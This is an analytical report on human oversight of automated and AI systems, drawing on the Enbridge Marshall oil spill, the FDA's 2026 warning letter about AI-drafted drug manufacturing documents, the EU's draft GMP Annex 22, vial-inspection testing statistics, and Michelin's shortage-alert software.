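Monday's day operator looked back through the stored readings, saw the pressure drop at Marshall during Sunday's shutdown and immediately told a shift lead. At 10:16 the other shift lead asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk along the line. The manager didn't think it was necessary, partly because, he said, "We haven't had any phone calls", and he was comfortable with the control room starting the line a third time. Residents had been calling 911 for almost 13 hours, but nobody had told Enbridge. The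 gas company employee called at 11:17, and staff closed the valves around the rupture a minute later.

The two restarts pumped about 683,436 gallons into the broken line, or 81% of the spill. At the rate the night operator reported, ten minutes of pumping would have added about 66,000 gallons. Under the ten-minute rule, field workers would have had to check the line before a restart, so following it would have prevented most of the spill even if everyone had still blamed column separation.

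The night operator had the authority to stop the line and suspected a leak, but he deferred to shift leads, who deferred to the analyst. The analyst later told investigators that it was the operator's job to decide whether there was a leak. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had become the team's leader in practice, although he was outside the chain of command. It compared how the supervisor deferred to the analyst with a 1990 runway collision in Detroit, where a captain returning from a long absence let his first officer guide him onto an active runway.

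### Testing the moral crumple zone

After accidents like this, people often blame the person at the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that an operator may be held responsible for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

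One of Elish's two examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the control room had no direct gauge for an important water level. Newspapers attributed the accident to human error. The other example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose so far that the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever they began to correct the mistake. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor.

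Elish considers this pattern most likely when an accident is highly publicized and the operators could tell that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. In the 1980s, by contrast, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The harm emerged slowly, and by the time it became public, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer.

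Some of the public language about Marshall fits Elish's account. The safety board's chairman, Deborah Hersman, said that Enbridge's employees had "performed like Keystone Kops", the bungling policemen of silent films, according to the trade magazine ISHN. Michigan Public ran the headline *Enbridge employees compared to 'Keystone Cops' in 2010 Kalamazoo River oil spill* (2012).

The official findings fit it much less well. The NTSB did criticize the control room staff, but in its statement of probable cause it blamed cracks in the pipe, weak federal regulation, and "pervasive organizational failures" at Enbridge, including poor maintenance, training and public information. Operators in Edmonton had no influence over most of these problems.

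People had also dismissed an earlier warning about the cracks. In 2005 a junior analyst at an inspection contractor classified the defect that later ruptured as a cluster of cracks. A supervisor changed this to a single crack, for which Enbridge had a different test, and the company left the pipe in the ground. When the contractor re-examined the data after the accident, it found that the junior analyst had been right and that the longest crack measured 3.5 inches. Enbridge's rule was to dig up the pipe if a cluster contained a crack of 2.5 inches or more.

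Enbridge's treatment of its staff is more evidence of a crumple zone. The company temporarily moved three operators and two shift leads out of the control room. It also tested operators and shift leads for drugs and alcohol, but not the analysts or on-call supervisors. The NTSB criticized this omission because the analysts and supervisors had played critical roles.

Even so, the night operator does not fit Elish's idea well. He had the authority to stop the line, a rule that required him to use it, and enough information to suspect a leak. The staff also did not protect the software's reputation, since they had spent the night blaming it for alarms that were correct.

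### Changes after the spill

Enbridge moved oversight of the control room from its customer service division to operations and added technical specialists to help operators. It banned staff from overriding approved procedures, introduced written rules for shift handovers and retrained everyone on column separation and the ten-minute limit. It also installed more flow meters on Line 6B so the software could check shorter sections.

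Analysts could now tell the control room only whether an alarm was valid, so they could no longer recommend a restart. But an operator could still take "not valid" to mean "no leak" unless the term is clearly understood to mean that the alarm can't show whether there is a leak.

Enbridge doubled its emergency simulator sessions to two a year. Before the accident, the simulators had not included the leak-detection alarms, so operators had practised spotting leaks from pressure changes alone. Operators, shift leads, analysts and supervisors had not trained together either. The NTSB recommended twice-yearly joint exercises that included the leak-detection software.

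The federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, kept Line 6B closed until September 2010, then allowed it to reopen at reduced pressure. In July 2012 it cited Enbridge for 24 violations and proposed a penalty of nearly $3.7 million. Eleven concerned the control room's failure to follow procedures, and three concerned its failure to stop the line. The NTSB urged the regulator to require team training and to extend its competence tests from operators to everyone involved in operating decisions.

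Enbridge later came under a consent decree, a court-approved settlement, that covered leak detection and control room operations. It required the company to report on its leak alarms and submit to checks by an independent third party. The company's January 2018 report also includes a table of temporary suspensions of the leak-detection software (Enbridge, 2018).

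## Medicines factories: who must check the software's work

At Enbridge, the analyst and the operator each thought the other had to decide whether the pipeline was leaking. That misunderstanding is less likely in US medicines factories, because federal regulations make one group, the quality unit, responsible for approving or rejecting procedures, specifications and products. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforced those regulations against a company that had used AI agents to write its documents. This was the agency's first citation of a drug maker for improper reliance on AI, according to a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026).

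The company, Purolea Cosmetics Lab, made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. FDA investigators inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025. The warning letter, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April, reports their findings. Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created product specifications, which set the limits a drug must meet, as well as procedures and master production records, which specify how staff must make each batch.

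### Documents that nobody had properly checked

FDA objected that Purolea had not reviewed its AI-drafted documents for accuracy and compliance, which violated paragraph (c) of section 211.22 of the drug regulations. It did not object to the company using AI to draft them. Paragraph (c), in eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, requires the quality unit to approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Other paragraphs give the unit authority over ingredients, packaging and finished drugs, and require the company to put the unit's duties in writing. eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* also requires the unit to review all production records before a batch leaves the factory.

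These duties apply regardless of who wrote the document, so a specification drafted by an AI agent needs the same approval as one drafted by a trainee.

The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. The company replied that it had not known about this requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

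FDA based the requirement on section 211.100. Its first paragraph requires written production procedures designed to ensure that drugs have the identity, strength, quality and purity they are supposed to have (govinfo, *§ 211.100 Written procedures; deviations*, 2019). The relevant departments must draft, review and approve these procedures, and the quality unit must then review and approve them. The second paragraph requires staff to follow the procedures, document their work as they do it, and justify any deviation (FindLaw, *§ 21.211.100 Written procedures; deviations*).

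Neither paragraph contains the words "process validation", but FDA treats validation as one of the section's requirements and expects drug makers to know that. Someone who read only the section could miss the requirement, whether or not they used an AI agent.

Reviewing the AI's documents more carefully might not have solved this problem. A careful reader could have caught a wrong limit in a specification, but there was no validation document to read. To notice that it was missing, someone in the quality unit had to know the law without relying on the agent. The inspector in the earlier example had the same problem, because they saw only the flagged parts.

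### What FDA demanded, and what AI had not caused

Purolea had already stopped making drugs by the time FDA wrote to it. If it starts again and uses AI for work covered by the manufacturing rules, an authorized member of its quality unit must review and clear anything the AI produces or recommends. FDA also advised the company to have a qualified consultant audit the whole operation before it tries to settle its case with the agency. The consultant is more likely than the quality unit's review to fix the missing validation, because an outside expert can look for work that nobody has done.

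FDA also asked Purolea which drugs it had discontinued and how it would verify that those still on the market and within their expiry dates met their specifications. It asked for advance notice of any restart. Purolea had 15 working days to respond.

Much of the letter has nothing to do with AI. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in several areas of the plant, and a loading door that opened directly onto the manufacturing area. The company released drugs without testing each batch for harmful microorganisms. It did not adequately test its ingredients and relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Two products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, were unapproved new drugs. The quality unit also failed to make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release, which it would have had to do even if people had written all the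 documents.

The case is therefore poor evidence of how much harm AI-written documents do, because FDA gave no example of a specification that the agents had got wrong, and a plant with untested batches and insects would have been in trouble anyway. It is better evidence that responsibility stays with the company, which could not pass its legal duty to the AI agent or blame it for its own ignorance of the law. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) did not take the letter to mean that the agency opposes AI.

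### Europe's draft rules

The European Union may go further and keep some kinds of AI out of important manufacturing decisions. In July 2025 regulators published a draft annex on AI to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards that medicines factories must meet. Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it together with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

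PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers software that has learned from data and is used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, manufacturers should use only static, deterministic models in these applications. A static model does not keep learning while in use, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. Manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models, which can answer the same question differently each time, for critical work. These models may help with other work if qualified staff are responsible for making sure that the output is suitable.

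It is unclear how the draft would treat documents like Purolea's. A specification helps determine which batches reach patients, so writing one looks like a critical application. If it is, the draft would exclude language models from a task that FDA allows if the quality unit reviews the result. But the draft does not define "direct impact", so a manufacturer could argue that the model's impact is only indirect because a person has to approve the text first.

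A camera that sorts glass vials of an injectable medicine fits the draft much better. Suppose a factory fills 10,000 vials per shift and wants software to reject those with cracks or floating particles, which its inspectors now look for by eye. Air bubbles are harmless but can look like particles.

Before testing the software, an expert in the process would have to describe its intended use, including common and rare variations in the camera images, such as tinted glass or a bubble next to the stopper. The expert would also set acceptance criteria, which must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. The factory therefore has to know how good its human inspectors are, which it could measure by slipping known defects into their work.

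The draft also recommends dividing the inputs into subgroups, for example by type of defect, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If the test contained 90 cracked vials and 10 with particles, software that caught every cracked vial but only half of the vials with particles would have an overall detection rate of 95%.

Each subgroup has to be large enough to give reliable figures. If the inspectors now catch 95% of cracked vials, the factory might want to be 95% confident that the software does at least as well. It would then need to test 59 cracked vials without a miss, because software with a detection rate of exactly 95% would pass such a test by luck just under 5% of the time:

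0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

If the software missed one vial, the factory would need 93 in total. If one vial in 2,000 is cracked, collecting even 59 cracked vials from normal production would mean going through about 118,000. The factory would also need separate vials for training, because the software should not be tested on vials it learned from and its developers should not have access to the test data. Independent experts or laboratory tests might have to confirm which vials are defective.

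During the test, the system should record which features led to each decision, for instance in a heatmap, and somebody should check that those features were relevant. This check could reveal that the software was reacting to a reflection on the glass. The draft does not require the factory to show the heatmap to inspectors after the test, although seeing heatmaps helped the workers at Siemens.

### Confidence scores and unfamiliar vials

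The system should also log a confidence score for each result. If the score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the software mark the vial "undecided" instead of giving an unreliable result. This would be an allocation rule, as described earlier. If the software classified 9,800 vials and marked 200 undecided, an inspector could check those 200 in 100 minutes, at 30 seconds each.

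Such a rule works only if the software is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, which may not be the case, particularly with vials unlike those in its training data. If the factory switched to a supplier with slightly tinted glass, the software might pass cracked vials with high confidence, and no inspector would see them. To prevent this, the draft requires manufacturers to evaluate any change in the process or in the objects the software examines, and to monitor whether new inputs resemble those the software was tested on.

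Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a failure at a European medicines company. Its AI tool read reports of deviations (departures from normal procedure) and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. When the company later compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory making sterile products, while this site did packaging. It gave lower ratings to reports that lacked familiar words such as "sterile", and some of the deviations should have been rated high risk.

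The account comes from a consultant who advised the unnamed company, so outsiders can't check it. But the mechanism is plausible, and it shows a limit of approving outputs one at a time. A person who sees a single "medium" rating has little reason to suspect it, but would find it much easier to question a table of 200 ratings from the same site with no "high" among them.

### Less testing, more monitoring

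Because thorough tests are expensive, a factory may prefer to test the camera less and have an operator make the final decision. Under section 3.3 of the draft, the description of the intended use should then include the operator's responsibility, and the factory should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under section 10.5, the factory should keep records of the human review. Someone may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the model has been tested.

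Suppose the factory tests the software on only 15 cracked vials and it catches them all. At the same level of confidence, its true detection rate could be as low as 82%. Whether the inspector can catch the cracked vials it misses depends on which vials she sees.

| | Software decides | Inspector decides on rejected vials | Inspector decides on every vial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked vials in the software test | 59, no misses | 15, no misses | 15, no misses |
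| Lowest plausible detection rate of the software | 95% | 82% | 82% |
| Who could catch a crack the software passed | Nobody, unless the vial is undecided | Nobody | The inspector |
| Inspector's time at 5 seconds a vial | None for settled vials | Minutes, if rejects are few | About 14 hours |

If the inspector sees only the vials that the software rejects and confirms 95% of the cracked ones, together they might catch as few as 78% of all cracked vials (0.82 × 0.95). Monitoring her in this arrangement cannot replace testing the software, because it would not show the factory how many cracked vials the software passes.

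It can do so only if she also examines the vials the software passes. A "pass" is an output too, so a procedure for reviewing every output should include it. But the factory would then still be inspecting every vial manually, in addition to using the camera.

The factory would also have to monitor the inspector under her actual working conditions. Her old results from inspecting vials by eye may no longer apply once a screen marks vials as good for her. The factory could slip in cracked vials that the screen marks as good and count how many she catches. If she catches 18 out of 20, her true rate could still be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so the factory would need many more such vials for every inspector, and would have to keep testing. Section 3.3 may reduce the work on the software, but tests of the staff replace much of it.

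Pharmaceutical Online's consultant considers the monitoring the harder part, because most teams are more used to testing software than to showing that a person reviews consistently. The draft would also let a factory write that the inspector is responsible for the final decision without specifying how long she has, what she sees, or whether she may stop the line. Records of her approvals would not show these things either, particularly where software lets staff approve many items at once.

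Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, proposes testing the person and the software together. He models this on the media fill, in which a factory that makes sterile drugs runs its normal process with a liquid that would reveal contamination. Operators do their usual work during the test, so the result depends on them as well as on the room and equipment. Drapeau would similarly qualify a person to use a specific version of a system for a specific task, and would reassess that qualification when the version changes.

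For the vials, this means measuring how many defects get past the inspector and camera combined, which is the figure that matters to patients. It would also add paperwork, especially if a supplier updates the software every month.

### The dispute over generative AI

Industry groups want EMA to drop the exclusion of generative models. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, an industry association, argued in its consultation response, ISPE (2025), that manufacturers should be able to use generative, probabilistic and continuously learning models even in critical applications, provided that they evaluate them rigorously and control the risks. It said a ban would hold back innovation. It also objected to dividing all applications into critical and non-critical, because risk comes in degrees, and asked for a definition of "direct impact".

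The objection to sorting models into only critical and non-critical is reasonable. A model that suggests wording for a cleaning procedure and one that releases batches might both count as critical, although a mistake by the second could do far more damage. ISPE's suggestions for testing generative models are less convincing. They include checking for relevance and coherence, but a specification can be relevant and coherent and still give the wrong dose limit.

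ISPE also considered section 10.5 too prescriptive. It worried that checking every output would discourage companies from using machine learning, and suggested automated monitoring that alerts experts when something unusual happens. That would save time, but in the vial example it would help only if the missed cracks produced an unusual signal, which might never happen if the software had always passed one in five cracked vials.

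Determinism is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. It lets a factory inspector repeat a test and get the same answer, which helps when investigating a failure. But a deterministic model can make the same mistake every time. It can also accept a vial in one photograph and reject the same vial in another, because two photographs are never quite identical.

Drapeau argues that language models would struggle to meet the draft's requirements even if the explicit exclusion were removed. A manufacturer using a supplier's model usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't prove that the data didn't include its test cases. When asked to explain an answer, the model generates more text, which may not reflect how it produced the answer. The probabilities it assigns to words don't measure whether a statement is true. The supplier may also change the model without the manufacturer noticing.

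He also points out that medicines factories have always relied on people, who vary from day to day, and have managed that variation through training, procedures and checks. He sees no reason to demand that AI be perfectly repeatable. The comparison is limited, though, because a faulty update to a shared model could affect every site at once, while an inspector's bad day doesn't stop her colleagues from doing their jobs well.

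The FDA approaches the same problem differently. Its January 2025 draft guidance, as Drapeau describes it, sets out seven steps for assessing whether a model is credible for a defined use, rather than proposing to validate the model itself.

### From the workshop to a final text

EMA has at least been willing to reconsider the draft. EMA (2026) told industry groups in February that it had received about 1,300 comments and expected to publish a final version by the end of the year. Its drafting group had finished reviewing the comments by April, according to Paris's (2026) industry conference report, *European GMP Regulations*. Many commenters did not want the guidance to ban particular technologies outright.

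EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, described on its *Good manufacturing practice* page. Experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. The main subject was whether "guardrails" could make generative AI safe enough for medicines manufacturing. EMA used the word for any mechanism that prevents, detects or contains wrong output, which is broader than the fixed limits on prices discussed earlier.

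EMA asked how much human oversight manufacturers would still need with guardrails in place, and what evidence would show that the guardrails worked. It also asked whether there were critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations for all six topics and allows 55 minutes for human oversight and accountability, including questions. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, but the companies that want to use the technology took the lead in presenting the evidence.

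The workshop did not by itself change the rules. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online, and the published text still excluded generative models from critical uses. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission. Even if the inspectors meet that target, the Commission must still publish the annex before manufacturers can rely on its wording.

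### Inspection outside medicines

A factory that makes circuit boards or bicycle brakes has no quality unit as US drug regulations define it. In the EU, its managers might expect the AI Act of 2024 to fill the gap, since Article 14 covers human oversight. It requires suppliers to design AI systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires companies that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

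However, these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and systems used for ordinary product inspection are generally not high-risk. Under Article 6 of the Act as adopted, a system can be high-risk for either of two reasons.

One is that the software is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that stops a press when a worker's hand comes too close would fit the definition of a safety component. A camera that checks finished brake levers is different, because it stays in the factory and does not become part of the lever. The same is true of a camera that checks pacemakers, although one of those laws covers the pacemaker itself.

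Inspection software that passes a cracked lever could endanger people, but that does not seem enough to bring it within the Act's definition of a safety component. The definition includes a component whose failure endangers people, which supports a wider reading. But the software would still have to be a component of a product that needs an outside assessment, and at most it is a component of the inspection machine.

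An AI system can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses in education, employment, policing and critical infrastructure. The list includes monitoring and evaluating workers but not checking manufactured goods. A factory could therefore use AI to inspect its vials without having to meet Article 14, but could come under the high-risk rules if it used AI to evaluate its inspectors' performance. Section 3.3 of the draft annex calls for monitoring of operators, which a factory could do without AI, using seeded defects and a spreadsheet.

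The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive matters more when a defective product injures someone. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

Suppose software and an inspector both pass a cracked brake lever, which then breaks and injures a cyclist. The cyclist has to prove that the lever was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer is therefore liable whether the software, the inspector or both missed the crack, and careful inspection is not in itself a defence.

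The manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence would rarely help with a crack. If an X-ray or a better photograph could have revealed the crack, the defence fails even if this factory's camera could not.

The directive does not make the inspector liable, because she is an employee and not the manufacturer. It is less clear whether the software supplier is liable. The directive treats software as a product and can make the supplier of a defective component liable as well, but inspection software is hard to describe as a component of the brake lever. The cyclist could try to argue that the software was itself a defective product, because it was meant to stop dangerous levers leaving the factory, but would still have to show that it caused the injury. A manufacturer that wants the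 supplier to share the cost will probably have to rely on their contract or on national law, because the directive gives only natural persons a right to compensation.

Inspection records can still affect the outcome. If the cyclist presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the lever was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A log might show that the software flagged the crack and the inspector cleared it two seconds later, which would make it hard to claim that the lever left the factory intact. If the log showed that both the software and the inspector passed the lever, it would help the manufacturer argue that the crack appeared later, since a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that probably did not exist when it sold the product. How strongly the log supports that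 argument depends on how often the software and the inspector miss the same cracks, and a factory that has never measured this will have little evidence of it to give the court.

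## Warning planners of late tyre deliveries at Michelin

Michelin, the French tyre maker, tested software that warns planners of coming shortages, such as a warehouse running short of tyres in two weeks. *A Machine Learning-Based System for Predicting Service-Level Failures in Supply Chains* (Gauthier Melançon, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) describes the tests, which used data from September 2016 onwards. Planners can still prevent a predicted shortage, whereas a brake lever is already cracked or sound when a camera photographs it. If they do prevent the shortage, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

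The software covered car tyres that European garages order only a few days before they need them. If a garage expects delivery within 48 hours, the warehouse has a deadline for getting the tyres ready. The service level is the share of tyres ready by that deadline, so it does not count delays on the road to the garage. The software predicted whether the service level for one type of tyre at one warehouse would fall below Michelin's target in a given week.

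Michelin had about 4,000 types of tyre and 15 warehouses in this market, which made up to 60,000 combinations. Planners closely watched the most important products. For the rest, they stepped in only after service had dropped well below target, because checking everything would have cost too much.

### From 35 inputs to one risk

Every Monday, the software estimated the risk of a failure in the week starting 14 days later. It used 35 inputs, which the team grouped by cause. One group concerned safety stock, the reserve a warehouse holds against surprises such as a sudden rise in demand.

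| Cause shown to planners | Inputs | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 15 | Factory output against the plan, and factory stock against expected needs and safety stock |
| Logistics | 5 | Recent delays between factory and warehouse, and how full the warehouse is |
| Safety stock at the warehouse | 7 | Current and projected stock against the target, and planned changes in safety stock |
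| Unknown | 8 | The service level in recent weeks |

Some inputs were substitutes for data the team did not have. It had no records of machine breakdowns, for example, so it compared each factory's output with the plan. Michelin had not archived its demand forecasts for each tyre at each warehouse, so the software could not use them. The eight inputs in the last row help to predict late deliveries but do not indicate why they happen.

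The software combines the inputs using boosted decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the warehouse holds less than half its safety stock, and ends in a number. Each new tree learns to correct the errors that remain after the earlier ones. Michelin's version had 75 trees, each with up to five questions in a row:

log-odds of failure = starting value + 0.1 × (tree 1 + tree 2 + … + tree 75)

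If p is the probability of a failure, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). The factor of 0.1 limits each tree's influence.

The team trained the software on about a year of data for 95 types of 17-inch summer tyre, then tested it on the period from 21 September to 12 December 2017. About 12.5% of cases were failures, so alerts issued at random would have been right that often. The software did much better. Overall, it did slightly better still when the team applied it to all 4,000 types without retraining, but its precision was lower among the highest-risk alerts.

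In his master's thesis, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Systems* (2019), lead author Gauthier Melançon writes that planners started with the highest risks and worked down the list until they ran out of time. The alerts at the top therefore mattered most, and planners cared more about precision than about the detection rate. Ranking by probability puts a 90% chance of being 4 tyres short above a 50% chance of being 400 short, and the thesis suggests taking the importance of each failure into account.

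### Dividing a prediction among its causes

For each alert, the software showed planners how much each input had contributed to the prediction. It calculated these contributions using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

Suppose a factory is behind plan and a warehouse is low on stock, and that together these add 3.0 to the log-odds of a failure. Counting the production problem first, it adds 1.0 and the low stock then adds 2.0. Counting the low stock first, it adds only 0.6 and the production problem adds 2.4, because a late factory matters more when the warehouse is nearly empty. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

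production = (1.0 + 2.4) / 2 = 1.7

safety stock = (2.0 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.3

The two values add up to 3.0 again. Calculating them exactly for 35 inputs would mean considering 2³⁵ (about 34 billion) combinations, so the software used Tree SHAP, a much faster method designed for decision trees. It then added up the values for each cause and displayed them as bars. In one example from the paper, the bars start at a baseline risk of 15.1% and end at a prediction of 74.7%. Production raised the risk most, recent poor service and low safety stock also raised it, and good logistics slightly reduced it.

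The bars show which inputs drove the prediction, which may not be what caused the shortage. If a warehouse runs low because a forecaster underestimated demand, the chart will probably show safety stock as the source of the risk, since the inputs don't include the forecast for that tyre and warehouse.

Planners also needed a risk figure they could interpret. The team replaced the software's raw score with the precision it had achieved at that score on past data, as Gauthier Melançon, Grangier and colleagues (2019) explain in an earlier version of the paper. A planner could then read 70% as meaning that seven in ten such alerts had been right. But precision normally covers all alerts at or above a given score, and if the team calculated it that way, the figure was too high for an alert that only just reached that score.

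### Three tests of a useful alert

The software produced more alerts than anyone could investigate, so the team and the planners agreed on three tests. An alert had to reveal something the planners did not already know, such as a shortage at a warehouse nobody was worried about. The planners had to be able to act on it. And the tyre had to be important enough, for instance in sales volume, to justify the effort and cost.

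Planners could write their own filters to hide alerts. They typically hid alerts about factories and warehouses with known problems, unavoidable transport delays, and tyres that Michelin sold in small numbers or had discontinued. The hidden alerts could still be useful to others, such as salespeople, who could warn customers about delays that planners could not prevent.

When the team tested the software only on alerts that were new to planners and that they could act on, its precision fell. Suppose it issues 100 alerts, 60 of them about factories that planners already know are behind. These are easy to get right, so 54 are correct, compared with 16 of the other 40. The precision is 70% for all the alerts but 40% after planners hide the 60 they don't need. The same software scores lower because the second figure excludes the easy alerts, which told planners what they already knew.

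The two-week warning was a compromise. A warning that a warehouse will run out tomorrow is useless if new stock takes a week to arrive, but if the warning comes too early, the next regular plan may solve the problem anyway. The time at which somebody reads the alert also matters. *Technology-Enabled Fuel Supply Chain Resilience* (2026) simulated fuel deliveries in which staff recorded outgoing fuel at 8 p.m., so nobody read the resulting alerts until the next working morning. The system still cut supply delays by 25% compared with the manual process, but recording fuel at 11 a.m. as well increased the reduction to 37%.

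### The override that did nothing

During ten weeks of live tests on summer tyres, planners noticed a series of similar alerts about tyres that sold in small numbers. They investigated and found that Michelin's systems were calculating safety stock incorrectly. Gauthier Melançon writes that the target was zero for a few products. The fault affected about 25,000 tyres that week.

The planners entered new targets by hand for the tyres with alerts. A few weeks later, they discovered that the override function was also broken, so their changes had had no effect. Michelin repaired both faults, and a month after the discovery the number of affected tyres had fallen by 89%, to about 2,800. That figure counts tyres with a faulty target, so it does not show how many more reached customers on time.

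The planners had the authority to replace any target they thought was wrong, but the default applied to every tyre whatever they typed. Anyone reading a log of their overrides would have thought they were dealing with the problem. The planners had little reason to be suspicious at first, because after a target is raised, it takes time for factories to make the extra tyres or for other sites to send them. But if they had looked up the targets in the planning system the next day, they would probably have seen that nothing had changed.

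Researchers checked more thoroughly in Sierra Leone, where software recommended how to divide medicines among health facilities and district managers could override it. For *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026), they collected the local allocation documents for the second quarter of 2023 and checked them against invoices, which are better evidence of what happened than a number on a planner's screen. The average difference from the recommendations, on a normalized scale, ranged from 0 in one district to 0.109 in another.

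The alerts exposed other faults at Michelin. Forecasts for some tyres adapted too slowly to demand, and the plan ran down stocks of tyres due to be discontinued while customers were still buying them. Gauthier Melançon considers finding such recurring faults the project's most important contribution. The evidence for these faults is also stronger than the evidence for the later gains in service, because staff could confirm each fault directly.

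### Raising stock automatically

In the final trial, planners used the software for six weeks on the full range of tyres. At first they made corrections by hand, but these affected few tyres. For the last three weeks, they introduced a rule that automatically changed the safety-stock target when safety stock at the warehouse was the main cause of an alert. The rule did not apply to alerts caused mainly by production or logistics, because a higher target does not help if the factory cannot make the tyres or nobody can deliver them. The Shapley values therefore determined which alerts were handled automatically and which went to a person.

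The rule covered 23% of sales volume. Gauthier Melançon and colleagues compared each tyre's service level in the week of the prediction with its level three weeks later. "Points" in the table are percentage points.

| | Service, rule applied | Service, no action | Demand, rule applied | Demand, no action | Days of stock, rule applied | Days of stock, no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big sellers | +4 points | −4 points | 0% | −3% | +1 | +6 |
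| Medium sellers | +14 points | +3 points | −7% | −10% | +2 | +9 |
| Small sellers | +14 points | +5 points | −2% | −21% | +4 | +15 |
| All, weighted by volume | +10 points | 0 points | −2% | −10% | +2 | +8 |

Service rose by 10 points where the rule applied and did not change elsewhere. Big sellers normally make up 60% of volume, and medium and small sellers 20% each. With that mix, the average gain under the rule would have been 8 points, so the rule presumably covered a smaller share of big sellers than usual. The different mix does not explain the result, though, because the two groups differed by 8 to 11 points within every category.

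The other columns show that neither lower demand nor fuller warehouses explains the improvement. Lower demand can make it easier to deliver on time, but demand fell more among the tyres without any action. Stock under the rule grew by only two days' worth of demand.

### Would the tyres have recovered anyway?

In the trial, the software assigned tyres to the rule because they seemed likely to be late, not at random, and eight of its inputs measured how late they had been recently. Suppose the service level for a tyre usually varies around 88%, but a delayed lorry and a large order reduce it to 70%. Three weeks later it will probably be closer to 88% even if nobody does anything, which would look like a gain of up to 18 points. This is called regression to the mean, and it can make almost any treatment of extreme cases look effective.

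However, the software was meant to predict which tyres would be late two weeks later, so its correct alerts should have identified tyres that would not recover in time. Many alerts were wrong, though, particularly those that gave planners new information, and a wrongly flagged tyre would have met its target without help.

For several weeks, planners "corrected" tyres without changing anything because the override was broken. Any improvement in those tyres would have shown how much flagged tyres recover by themselves, but the paper gives no service levels for them.

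Michelin could also have compared the results with the predicted risks. If 1,000 alerts had an average risk of 60%, about 600 of the tyres would be expected to be late. If only 450 were late after the rule changed their targets, the rule might have prevented about 150 late deliveries. This comparison would have worked only if the predicted risks were accurate.

A higher target at one warehouse may also take tyres away from another. Service for big sellers outside the rule fell by 4 points. If some of their tyres went to warehouses with higher targets, the comparison exaggerates the benefit to Michelin as a whole. However, stocks of those big sellers grew by six days of demand, so a general shortage seems unlikely.

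Regression to the mean and transfers between warehouses would both make the 10-point figure too high, while the smaller fall in demand under the rule could make it too low. The rule may well have helped, but the trial does not reliably show how much. A better trial would have applied the rule to a random half of the eligible tyre types and left the others alone for three weeks. Choosing whole types instead of individual warehouses would also have prevented transfers of the same tyre between the two groups.

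Everyone who evaluated the software worked for JDA Software, now Blue Yonder, at the time of the study, and so had an interest in its success. Blue Yonder reports on its website that Michelin has been its customer for 25 years. The evaluators' interest is a good reason to want an independent trial, but it does not make the figures wrong, and a paper written only to advertise the system might have left out the broken override.

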